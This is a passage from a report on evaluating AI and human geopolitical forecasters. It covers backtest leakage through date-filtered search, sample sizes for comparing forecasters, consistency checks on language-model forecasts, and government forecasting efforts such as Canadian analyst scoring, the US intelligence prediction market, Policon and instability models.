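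Zhang and Stadie propose testing for leakage by looking for a sudden loss of accuracy at the cutoff, or by comparing the model with an older one that can't have seen the outcomes. With these methods they found one sign of leakage among leading models, and no significant leakage in five others that had looked suspicious in a simple before-and-after comparison. Some backtests may therefore be free of leakage, but a buyer needs to see a check of this kind.

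AI forecasters that search the web add another source of leakage. Testers usually set the search engine to return only pages from before the question opened. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on about 390 resolved questions, with roughly 100 pages for each. At least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

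One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered results included a missile database from 2017 whose editors had kept adding launches through 2023, and a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that showed news of a launch in December 2023. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran settled another question, about whether there would be a war between them by 2024, because it ran to 2025 without mentioning one.

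The researchers then gave the pages to a language model, gpt-oss-120b, for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and 0.108 with pages that had serious leaks. This gap exaggerates the usual effect of leakage, because the researchers chose questions for which a page revealed the answer and showed the model the leaky pages without any clean ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI system, found much less leakage in its own backtest. A manual audit of 502 search records found 25 leaks, and removing every question that an automated judge had flagged changed the Brier score by only 0.17%. How much leakage distorts a backtest seems to depend heavily on the search tool and how the system uses it.

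A search engine can leak information even if every page it returns is old, because it ranks them with today's knowledge. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few outsiders had heard of before the pandemic.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses only questions that have resolved. If a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be "No", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be in the set only if the answer is "Yes". Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and 10% in another. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can be worse. One asked whether someone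 would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

### A war after the cutoff

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoided most of these problems by studying a conflict that began after the models' training had ended. Li, Li and Zhou chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the eve of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran to Iran's apology to its neighbours. At each moment, the models received only news articles published earlier. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the researchers left out the oldest ones once the text reached 480,000 characters. They asked 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran might try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

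The models had not been trained on the outcomes and could not search for them. Hindsight could still have affected the choice of questions, because the researchers chose the turning points partly by asking five people in the region which moments they remembered most vividly. Later news could also have reached the models through articles that outlets revised after publication.

The researchers repeated five broader questions at every moment, including whether the conflict would become a global war and how it was most likely to end. They recorded the answers but did not score them. Even among the 42 checkable questions, the answer was often "No" only because the event had not happened yet. The researchers allowed each event at least a week and counted it as a "No" if it hadn't happened by the time they wrote the paper. A model that gave 60% to something that happened a month later would have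 lost points. For this reason they present the work mainly as a study of how models reason. They found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics with many actors, which is discouraging for geopolitical forecasting.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Even without leakage, a test needs enough questions. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose two forecasters differ by 0.01 in mean Brier score, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15.

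1. Over *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15/√*n*.
2. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total.
4. So 0.01 = 2.80 × 0.15/√*n*, which gives √*n* = 42 and *n* = 1,764.

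The spring 2026 match between professionals and bots had 99 shared questions. With the same spread, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.042, but not much less.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 42 questions about the war with Iran would be equivalent to fewer than five. The 4,974 questions that Tiwari and colleagues used to test combinations of forecasts came from 4,119 separate events or data series, so correlation reduced their effective number by a much smaller proportion.

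Forecasts of rare events are harder to validate with a track record. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 3%. That difference could reverse the embassy decision described earlier.

1. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster who says 1% scores better by 0.03² − 0.01², or 0.0008.
2. If it happens, that forecaster scores worse by 0.99² − 0.97², or 0.0392.
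3. The average advantage is 0.99 × 0.0008 − 0.01 × 0.0392, or 0.0004.
4. The two results are 0.04 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.04 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.004, ten times the advantage.
5. The number of cases is (2.80 × 0.00398/0.0004)², or about 780.

The 780 cases must be independent and of the same kind, and the event would happen in about eight of them. A more lenient test that only has to rule out a rate of 3% would still need about 440 cases.

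No such set exists for nuclear use or war between great powers. The nuclear age has lasted 81 years, so treating each year as a case gives about a tenth of the number needed, and completing the set would require about eight nuclear attacks to occur. The years aren't independent, since the same leaders, alliances and weapons carry over from one to the next. They also aren't alike, because 1962 and 2026 differ in almost everything that matters. Counting every crisis between every pair of nuclear powers would add cases but make them less alike.

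An agency could instead score forecasts of more common events that might lead to such a war, such as mobilisations and border clashes. This would expose a poor forecaster, but someone who predicts mobilisations well may still misjudge which of them will end in war.

A general score is even less informative to an agency, because rare events hardly affect it. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10.

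No general or diplomat has 780 comparable cases either, and no expert on nuclear war has seen one of their own forecasts of it resolve as "Yes". If the lack of a track record disqualifies a machine from estimating that risk, it disqualifies the expert too.

Experts have limited track records even on ordinary questions. Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) traced a well-known claim that talented amateurs beat American intelligence analysts by 30% to a study that used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. When both groups' forecasts were combined the same way, the amateurs' advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant.

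The Ukraine case favours the analysts. American intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", but Metaculus's forecasters didn't put it above 50% until mid-February. However, this was only one war, and Brier scores require numerical probabilities, so they can't be calculated for terms like "notable".

### From a good score to a useful forecast

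A score describes performance on the questions in the test. Paleka and colleagues examined an early version of ForecastBench in which 3,220 of the 3,353 questions on security and defence came from the ACLED conflict database. Those questions followed a few templates, typically asking whether violence in some region would increase. Success on them is weak evidence that a system would foresee a coup in a country that has been quiet for thirty years. Past scores also become less informative as conditions and forecasters change. For example, when a company replaces the language model inside its product, the old record describes a system that nobody can use any more.

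Correlated questions also reward gambling. A contest in September 2024 might include many questions about American policy in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both results, while a gambler assumes that one candidate will win and has a good chance of topping the table if that candidate wins. The winner of a real contest for 2022 admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. With enough entrants, some will make such bets without meaning to, so the winner's score probably overstates their skill. Testing over several separate periods makes a lucky bet harder to repeat.

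A government often wants a different kind of forecast, one that tells it what will follow if it imposes sanctions. A conditional forecast gives the probability of war in cases where sanctions are in place. A causal forecast estimates how much the sanctions themselves would change that probability. If governments mostly impose sanctions in severe crises, war can be more likely in cases with sanctions than in cases without them, even when the sanctions reduce its probability.

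| Crisis | Chance of sanctions | Chance of war with sanctions | Chance of war without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 24% | 30% |
| Mild | 20% | 4% | 5% |

Suppose sanctions reduce the risk of war by a fifth, from 30% to 24% in severe crises and from 5% to 4% in mild ones. If 80% of the crises with sanctions are severe, war follows 20% of them (0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4%). If only 20% of the crises without sanctions are severe, war follows 10% of those (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). A forecaster who can't tell how severe a crisis is should forecast 20% with sanctions and 10% without, and will be perfectly calibrated. A minister who reads those forecasts as cause and effect will wrongly conclude that sanctions double the risk of war.

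The remedy is to make separate forecasts for severe and mild crises, and for each value of any other factor that affects both sanctions and war. Astral Codex Ten points out that ten such yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI system. This works only if the list includes the factors that matter, and no study has shown how well it works in practice.

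Researchers can't rerun a real crisis without sanctions to see what difference they made, so the Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to observe the effect directly. Skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to real states, but the results could at least show how much worse a system is at causal questions than at ordinary forecasting questions.

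FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers, but there is little evidence on how well AI systems make them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions about a year before the blog's article appeared. They did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The institute's experts thought that AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters and declined to guess whether they were better than an average intelligent person. A new benchmark was still some months away.

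Building a record of conditional forecasts also takes longer. If the condition comes true one time in ten, the earlier example would require 17,640 questions instead of 1,764.

Finally, a government's forecasts can change what happens. Suppose a system correctly gives a 60% chance of an attack, and the government responds by reinforcing the border, which halves the risk. The forecast's expected Brier score is then 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36, or 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get. If the government had ignored the warning, the expected score would have been 0.24. An agency can ask for the probability of an attack assuming no response, but once it responds, it can't score that forecast. Tournament forecasts rarely have this problem, because hardly anyone acts on them.

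### Checks that need no outcomes

Some faults in a forecaster are visible before any outcome is known. If a system gives 8% to a clash that kills at least one person and 12% to one that kills at least ten, at least one of the numbers is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests ten rules of this sort and measures each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For example, a forecaster who gives 60% to each of two rival candidates should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on each that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The two tickets cost $1.20 and at most one can pay out, so the forecaster loses at least 20 cents.

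The researchers then compared forecasters built on eight language models to see whether the more consistent ones had better Brier scores. The table gives the correlations between inconsistency and forecasting error, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
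| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Today's forecast equals the average forecast after possible new evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well, and the others predicted it weakly or erratically. The correlation for the evidence check on questions from forecasting sites rose from 0.20 to 0.77 when the researchers measured violations differently, so it isn't reliable. Models that forecast better also tend to do better at other tasks. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, only slightly lower than the correlations for all ten checks together.

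Those models are now old, and newer ones do better on simple tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it evaluated did very well on two measures of consistency among the possible outcomes of an event. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) still found frequent contradictions when they asked a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 related questions separately. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 20 percentage points more or less than 100%.

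Removing the contradictions does not necessarily improve accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model with no special training reconcile the forecasts, the results were perfectly consistent but their Brier score was 4% worse. They also trained a small model for the task. Given the reasoning behind each forecast, it removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, it improved the score by only 2.7%, presumably because a contradiction alone doesn't show which forecast to change. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, so some of the benefit may come from using more forecasts.

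The easiest check for an agency to run is to ask the same question in five ways and look at the spread of the forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used 464 Metaculus questions and found that models forecast less accurately when the prompt asked for a narrative, even with the same news articles. A large spread is a good reason to distrust a forecast, but a small one proves little, since a forecaster who says 50% to every question would show no spread at all.

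Responsiveness to evidence can also be judged by an exact standard. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance of war and thinks there is a 25% chance that the neighbouring state will mobilise next week. If mobilisation would raise the forecast to 50%, then a week without it should lower the forecast to 10%, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. Raising the forecast after mobilisation but leaving it unchanged otherwise would be inconsistent. Li, Li and Zhou cite EvolveCast, a study that found language models usually revise their forecasts too cautiously and inconsistently. In Li, Li and Zhou's own study, the models moved from expecting rapid containment to expecting a longer conflict as the news came in. This shows that the models responded to events, but not whether the size of their revisions was right.

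For nuclear war, checks like these are almost the only tests available, whether the forecaster is a person or a machine. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of nuclear use this year and also 1% over the next ten years is implying that the other nine years carry almost no risk, and should have to explain why. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, the ten-year figure would be about 10%. But 3% for this year and 26% for the decade would be just as consistent as 1% and 10%, and no logical check can show which pair is closer to the truth.

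## Forecasting models and scored forecasts inside governments

Most of the forecasts that governments use are easier to check than the risk of nuclear war. An agency that predicts the result of an election or the collapse of a ceasefire will usually learn within months whether it was right. Yet few agencies score their forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) explains that analysts seldom state probabilities as numbers, agencies don't routinely record what happened afterwards, and officials may be apprehensive about the results. The exceptions give some idea of how accurate existing human forecasts are, and of what officials do when offered a different one.

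### Scoring Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts by Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which reports on foreign affairs to the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the 15 analysts in its Middle East and Africa division put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal drafts, using a scale of nine values between 0/10 and 10/10. One draft gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would start a war in the next six months. A manager reviewed each forecast, and the analyst usually consulted other experts, so the numbers were closer to an office's view than to one person's. The numbers did not appear in the finished reports, where policymakers saw only phrases like "very unlikely".

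Two experts from outside the division then worked out what had happened. They could score 1,514 of the 2,315 forecasts, about two thirds. The division had given no number to 372 of the others, because words such as "could" and "might" were too vague. For another 381, the experts couldn't tell clearly whether the event had occurred. The few remaining forecasts were excluded for other reasons.

The analysts' forecasts were very accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.074 (lower is better) and 94% on the right side of 50%. Giving every event a probability equal to the share of events that happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts' score was still low when Mandel and Barnes included forecasts they had excluded. It was 0.090 when they put back the unclear outcomes with partial credit, and 0.097 when they instead treated the vague forecasts as 50%.

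The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074, compared with 0.125 for superforecasters in the first week of tournament questions, but this doesn't show that the analysts were better forecasters. The tournament's organisers avoided questions with obvious answers, whereas the analysts made whatever predictions their reports called for. One prediction was that intense distrust would almost certainly keep a country and a group from forming a stronger alliance. If 44% of the analysts' forecasts were near-certainties like this and scored 0.01, the analysts could have scored 0.125 on the rest, the same as the superforecasters, and still averaged 0.074 overall.

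The analysts' accuracy was probably not due only to easy questions. Experts sorted the forecasts by difficulty, and even in the harder group, when an event that happened was paired with one that didn't, the event that happened had received the higher probability about 91% of the time. Mandel and Barnes later took 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports for a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, and could score 2,013 of them after translating terms such as "likely" into numbers. These forecasts were also accurate, and the reports' most authoritative judgements were as accurate as the others. The 2014 study showed that the analysts forecast well, but it did not compare them with a statistical model, or even with a rule of always predicting no change, so it does not show that a machine would have done worse.

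The analysts' main fault was caution. Events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers, possibly because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and clients. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by extremizing the forecasts, as the Good Judgment Project did with its crowds. With their exponent of 2.2, a forecast of 75% becomes 92%. Extremizing reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

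An agency that adopted this correction would use a formula to override its analysts on every forecast. The evidence for doing so is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the exponent using the same forecasts on which they tested it. They advise other agencies to study their own records before adopting the correction. Rounding the corrected forecasts to the division's nine values worked almost as well on average but turned every 10% into 0%. The embassy that should take precautions when the risk of attack is above 2% would then take none when the corrected forecast was 10%.

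### American reports against a prediction market

American analysts looked much less accurate than a prediction market, but the researchers had to measure the analysts' accuracy indirectly. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on a classified network, where members of the intelligence agencies bet points instead of money. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) posted 99 forecasts on the market as questions. The forecasts came from 41 intelligence reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Leading experts from several agencies wrote the reports together and stated their forecasts only in words.

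To score those words, the researchers asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability each one implied. Most questions had two or three readers. The readers also gave their own probability for each event before and after reading the report.

Readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. One minister could take a report to mean a 20% chance of war and another a 70% chance. The Bay of Pigs estimate had the same defect, since it gave no number and left each reader to choose the probability. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), David Gray, the brigadier general who wrote that the invasion had "a fair chance", thought people would take this to mean "not too good".

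The market was more accurate than the reports as the readers interpreted them. Its forecasts missed the outcome by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for the reports. Traders had more recent information, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, which was smallest on the questions that reached the market longest after the report came out. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) disputes the study's conclusion and calculates Brier scores from its data.

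| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Reader's own, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Reader's own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Reader's interpretation of the report, allowing for later news | 0.238 |
| Reader's interpretation of the report | 0.252 |

By this measure, the reports did no better than answering 50% every time. But the readers, each working alone before opening the report, were about as accurate as the market. This undermines the view that the market did well because it combined the knowledge of a crowd. Mandel suggests it may have done well because its forecasters had volunteered, could pick their questions and could update whenever they liked, whereas an analyst has to write a report on an assigned topic by a deadline.

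The average score of 0.150 is suspicious. Mandel gives a standard deviation of 0.355 for it, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. This would require nearly every updated forecast to have been close to 0% or 100%, so there may be an error in the data.

Mandel's main objection is that the readers' interpretations reflected their own opinions. The correlation between the two was 0.52. Some correlation is unavoidable, because both are probabilities of the same event, and a reader who thinks an election result is obvious will probably find it described that way in the report. However, Stastny and Lehner had also found that when readers of the same report disagreed about it, their interpretations leaned towards their own prior views 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from unbiased readers. The study therefore can't show what probabilities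 the reports were meant to convey. It may still be a fair test of what a policymaker learns from a report, since policymakers bring their own opinions too.

Both the market and the reports scored worse than a forecaster who gave every question the same low probability would have. The study's calibration figures imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Answering 0% to every question would have scored about 0.18, slightly better than the market, and answering 30% would have scored 0.16. The comparison is approximate because Mandel's averages give more weight to questions with more readers. Intelligence reports often describe things that might go wrong, and most of those things don't happen. Of 24 events that the reports seemed to give around a 70% chance, only eight happened. An agency could correct much of this error by recording how often the events it warns about happen, without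 using a crowd or an AI system.

The reports seem to have been useful in other ways. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecast away from the one the report implied, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. One reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. Stastny and Lehner infer that readers learned something from the analysis of causes even when its conclusion was wrong. Recent news may also have helped, because the researchers asked readers to consider current events just before giving their final forecast. Stastny and Lehner suggest that agencies use crowds to forecast what will happen and written analysis to explain why. An agency could divide the work between AI forecasters and analysts in the same way.

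The two studies don't show that Canadian analysts are better than American ones, because the Canadians supplied their own numbers, while other people guessed the Americans' numbers from their prose. The American questions may also have been harder. Translating words into numbers doesn't always produce poor results. An earlier study by Lehner and others used readers' interpretations of unclassified reports and found calibration about as good as the Canadians'. Mandel proposes a fairer test, in which analysts working in the usual way and people in the market would answer the same questions. Some analysts would use official verbal terms and others would use numbers, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the market.

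### Why American agencies did not use the market

The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ran out in 2020, but hardly anyone used the forecasts. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national-security professionals about why. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. The IARPA tournaments that the Good Judgment Project won had even less effect on reports. Agencies circulated the project's training course, but none of the interviewees knew of an attempt to put forecasts from a crowd like the project's into a finished report.

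The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, and all knew about the market or the tournaments. The researchers mainly asked how to turn such experiments into permanent programmes. They then sorted each answer under the obstacle or obstacles it implied.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional incentive to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
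| Policymakers had little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms took too much time or effort to use | 8% |
| People distrusted an unfamiliar method | 8% |

These percentages reflect what well-informed people thought needed fixing, which may differ from what caused the market to fail. The low figures for difficulty and distrust are hard to interpret because people who never tried the forecasts had little chance to find them difficult or opaque. In response to a separate question, most interviewees said a report that includes a crowd's forecast should also explain the method.

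Only one of the three common obstacles relates to accuracy, and it concerns what people believed about the forecasts, not how good they were. One former user of intelligence thought policymakers found the percentages too "squishy" to act on. An analyst said he hadn't known the market was valuable and had assumed its participants were bored colleagues without real jobs. Better publicity might have changed such views. Some interviewees thought the agencies had tried the methods too early, before Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* made them famous.

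Even with a perfect track record, the market would have had problems with incentives. Analysts risked nothing by ignoring it. It gave a junior analyst's bet the same standing as a senior expert's, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise, and it recorded who had been wrong. One interviewee could understand why middle managers would be apprehensive about that record. Another thought that agencies usually need a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001 before they accept new sources.

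Nobody wanted to be responsible for the market either. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the American agencies, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside a research agency's remit. No office had the job of introducing new methods across all the agencies, and one interviewee said that sharing the responsibility meant no one took it.

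The third kind of obstacle was that the forecasts didn't give policymakers what they wanted. One interviewee thought the designers had made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". Another argued that major decisions seldom depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. But the difference matters when the threshold for action lies between the two, and an official who has never worked out the threshold can't tell whether the difference matters. Some said policymakers needed the reasons behind a probability, which the market didn't systematically collect, or that the questions were too far from their daily choices.

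Policymakers may also choose which forecasts to believe. In *Forecasting in Policymaking*, fp21 doubts that extra precision would change many officials' minds, and suggests that some would cite only the forecasts that support their existing views. But some officials want numbers. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, said that estimates of the "relevant betting odds" would help him (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, *Geopolitical Forecasting*, 2021). Samotin and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that differences in stated probabilities can affect national-security professionals' decisions.

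The market's forecasts came from the agencies' own employees, so distrust of machines can't explain much of this history. An accurate AI forecaster could fail for the same reasons the market did. The right to issue forecasts also gave analysts a lot of power, because they could leave the market's forecasts out without having to overrule them.

Sixty per cent of the interviewees supported a rule requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Analysts could still issue their own judgement. One supporter thought the rule would stop officials from cherry-picking as a report moved up the chain of command. Opponents expected analysts to treat it as a formality or to resent the forecasts even more. Many interviewees thought a powerful sponsor would help more. One suggested that if the president's daily intelligence briefing included some crowd forecasts,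 other offices would start using them to get the same attention.

### Policon at the CIA

The CIA used an algorithm for political forecasting long before the market existed. According to AFP's *Game theorists hope to solve world's crises* (2009), the agency applied a model called Policon to more than 30 countries between 1982 and 1986. Political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had developed the model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others are expected to do. The user lists everyone with a stake in a decision and gives each numbers for their position and influence, which the model uses to calculate the likely outcome.

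People kept a good deal of control over the forecast because they had to judge how influential each general or minister was. The economist Avinash Dixit told AFP that choosing what to put into such a model is "considerably an art". If an analyst overrates a general's influence, the forecast can be wrong even if the mathematics is right.

The CIA compared the model's forecasts with those of its analysts. AFP says that a declassified agency report credited Policon with hitting the "bull's-eye" twice as often as traditional analysis, and that the two methods taken together were accurate about 90% of the time. *The New Nostradamus*, an enthusiastic account of Bueno de Mesquita's work, quotes Stanley Feder, a former senior CIA analyst, as writing that the model itself was accurate 90% of the time. Both accounts could be right if each method was accurate about 90% of the time. The model's advantage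 would then have been its precision. For example, both methods might have predicted that a government would cut food subsidies, but the model would more often have been right about the size of the cut.

Feder says that the tests covered scores of issues and that the forecasts came before the events, so the tests are better evidence than a backtest. An agency's own assessment is also more credible than a developer's. But "90% accurate" isn't a Brier score, and how impressive it is depends on how hard the questions were. If the obvious guess about each issue would have been right 85% of the time, 90% is only a small improvement. AFP doesn't report who could overrule the model or whether its forecasts changed any decisions.

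Bueno de Mesquita's public predictions show how hard it can be to score a model like this from outside. In 2009 he told AFP he was optimistic that Israel and the Palestinians would reach a serious peace agreement around the end of Barack Obama's first term, leading to the creation of a Palestinian state, but that Israel would first need a different government. No such agreement followed, and Benjamin Netanyahu remained prime minister. The prediction was therefore either wrong or void, depending on whether the change of government was part of the forecast or a condition for it. In *The Predictioneer's Game*, Bueno de Mesquita makes the much broader claim that decision-makers can predict the outcome of virtually any international conflict if the basic input is accurate. This claim is very hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failed forecast on the input.

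These models address one complaint about the prediction market, that policymakers can't tell from a probability what to do. *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) gives a simplified example of a militant group deciding whether to offer talks or carry out another attack. The group values a negotiated deal at 100, another attack at 40, and being ignored or suppressed at 0.

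1. The group thinks the government is equally likely to compromise or to suppress it. Offering talks is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than 40, so the group offers talks.
2. The government declares that it never negotiates with terrorists. The group now puts the chance of a compromise at only 30%.
3. Offering talks is now worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is less than 40, so the group attacks again.

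The declaration reduced the group's uncertainty and led to more violence. An official could use a model like this to compare policies before choosing one. But the result depends on the assumed values. If the group valued another attack at 25 instead of 40, it would offer talks in both cases. Nobody can observe the true value, but the assumed value is visible, so an official who disagrees with the advice can dispute it. That is harder to do with an expert's general impression of the group.

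The same chapter recommends using such models to complement expert knowledge and stimulate debate, which would leave the final judgement with people. It lists as a past success that researchers who studied the incentives of Soviet leaders predicted the fall of the Soviet Union, but it cites a newspaper report from April 1995, more than three years after the event. The researchers may well have made the prediction before the collapse. To check, an outsider would need a dated copy of the forecast and the group's other forecasts from the same period.

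### Models that warn of instability

The Political Instability Task Force, another American programme, produces probabilities rather than predicted outcomes. It involves several government departments but is primarily a CIA project, according to slides from Parus Analytics. Hot Air's *The CIA has a team of clairvoyants* (2016) reports that the CIA recruited political scientists and other academics to build its models. The models estimate the chance of civil war, state collapse, genocide or a harmful change of regime in 167 countries, six months to two years ahead. People choose which kinds of crisis to forecast, and the models calculate the probabilities.

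The article quotes Marshall, a member of the task force, as saying that such models were "stuck at about 80 percent accuracy". He considered this good and said it was why the project had survived. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how accuracy was measured. If five of the 167 countries were heading for a crisis, a forecast of no crisis anywhere would be right about 162 of them, or 97%, while missing all five crises. The 80% may instead mean that the model correctly classifies 80% of the countries heading for a crisis and 80% of the others.

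| | Crisis follows | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a warning | 4 | 32 |
| Model gives no warning | 1 | 130 |

In this example the model gives 36 warnings, and only four (11%) are correct. A government that sent emergency aid to all 36 countries would waste most of it. But analysts who started with the flagged countries could ignore more than three quarters of the world and miss only one crisis. A model with this record would be a good way to decide which countries experts should examine first, though it would be a poor substitute for their judgment.

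Some of the apparent false alarms may be crises that a warning helped prevent. To judge whether the model was useful, someone would have to record the government's response next to each forecast.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for a similar effort in Asia, the Integrated Conflict Early Warning System. Slides from Parus Analytics give its budget as $40 million for 2007 to 2011. Software turned 8.5 million news stories from 27 sources into data on political events, which models were to use to forecast instability 6 to 24 months ahead. The slides list an accuracy of 70% to 80% as the project's objective, though people repeating the figure could easily mistake it for a measured result.

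The public record probably makes government models look better than they are. Agencies and developers have more reason to talk about a model that worked than about one they dropped, and classification can keep outsiders from checking either. Policon and the task force show that the CIA found statistical or mathematical forecasts worth having, but not how often such models succeed, because nobody has published a list of all the models governments tried.

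### What would be different for AI forecasters

Samotin and colleagues finished their interviews in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. They expected AI tools to meet many of the same obstacles as the prediction market, which seems right for some of the obstacles but not all.

An AI forecaster could give policymakers much of what they found lacking in the market. It gives reasons for its probabilities and can answer an official's question within minutes, whereas a crowd forecasts only on questions it finds interesting enough. An ambassador who wants to know how a border closure would affect next month's election wouldn't have to wait for a few hundred colleagues to place bets. Some interviewees wanted questions that followed the National Security Council's requests, and an AI system would make this much easier.

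The problems of ownership and incentives would remain. An office would still have to pay for the system, check its record and defend it when it is wrong. Senior experts may feel more threatened by a machine that outperforms them than by a market they could take part in. When the researchers asked who should run a future platform, ten interviewees chose the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies, and eight chose the National Intelligence Council, which had previously given up the market.

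Analysts would also still have work besides forecasting. *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, advises analysts to teach policymakers about the range of what intelligence can offer. This sometimes includes probabilities, but it also includes analysis that reduces surprise or explains what is uncertain. On this view, an agency could have a machine produce the probabilities and still do most of what it does for policymakers.

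Secrecy is likely to be a bigger problem for AI forecasters than it was for the market. Of the 18 interviewees who gave an opinion, nine wanted future crowd platforms to be unclassified, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only classified ones. An unclassified platform can draw on more people, and all the interviewees favoured including allies. Britain's intelligence community has its own crowd-forecasting programme, Cosmic Bazaar. With a commercial AI system, however, the question itself can be sensitive. A ministry that asks fifty times in one week about a coup in a friendly country reveals its concern to the company and to anyone who has broken into the company's servers. Running the system on a classified network would solve this and let it read secret reports, but the agency would then have to maintain and test it without much outside help.

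## Who answers for a forecast

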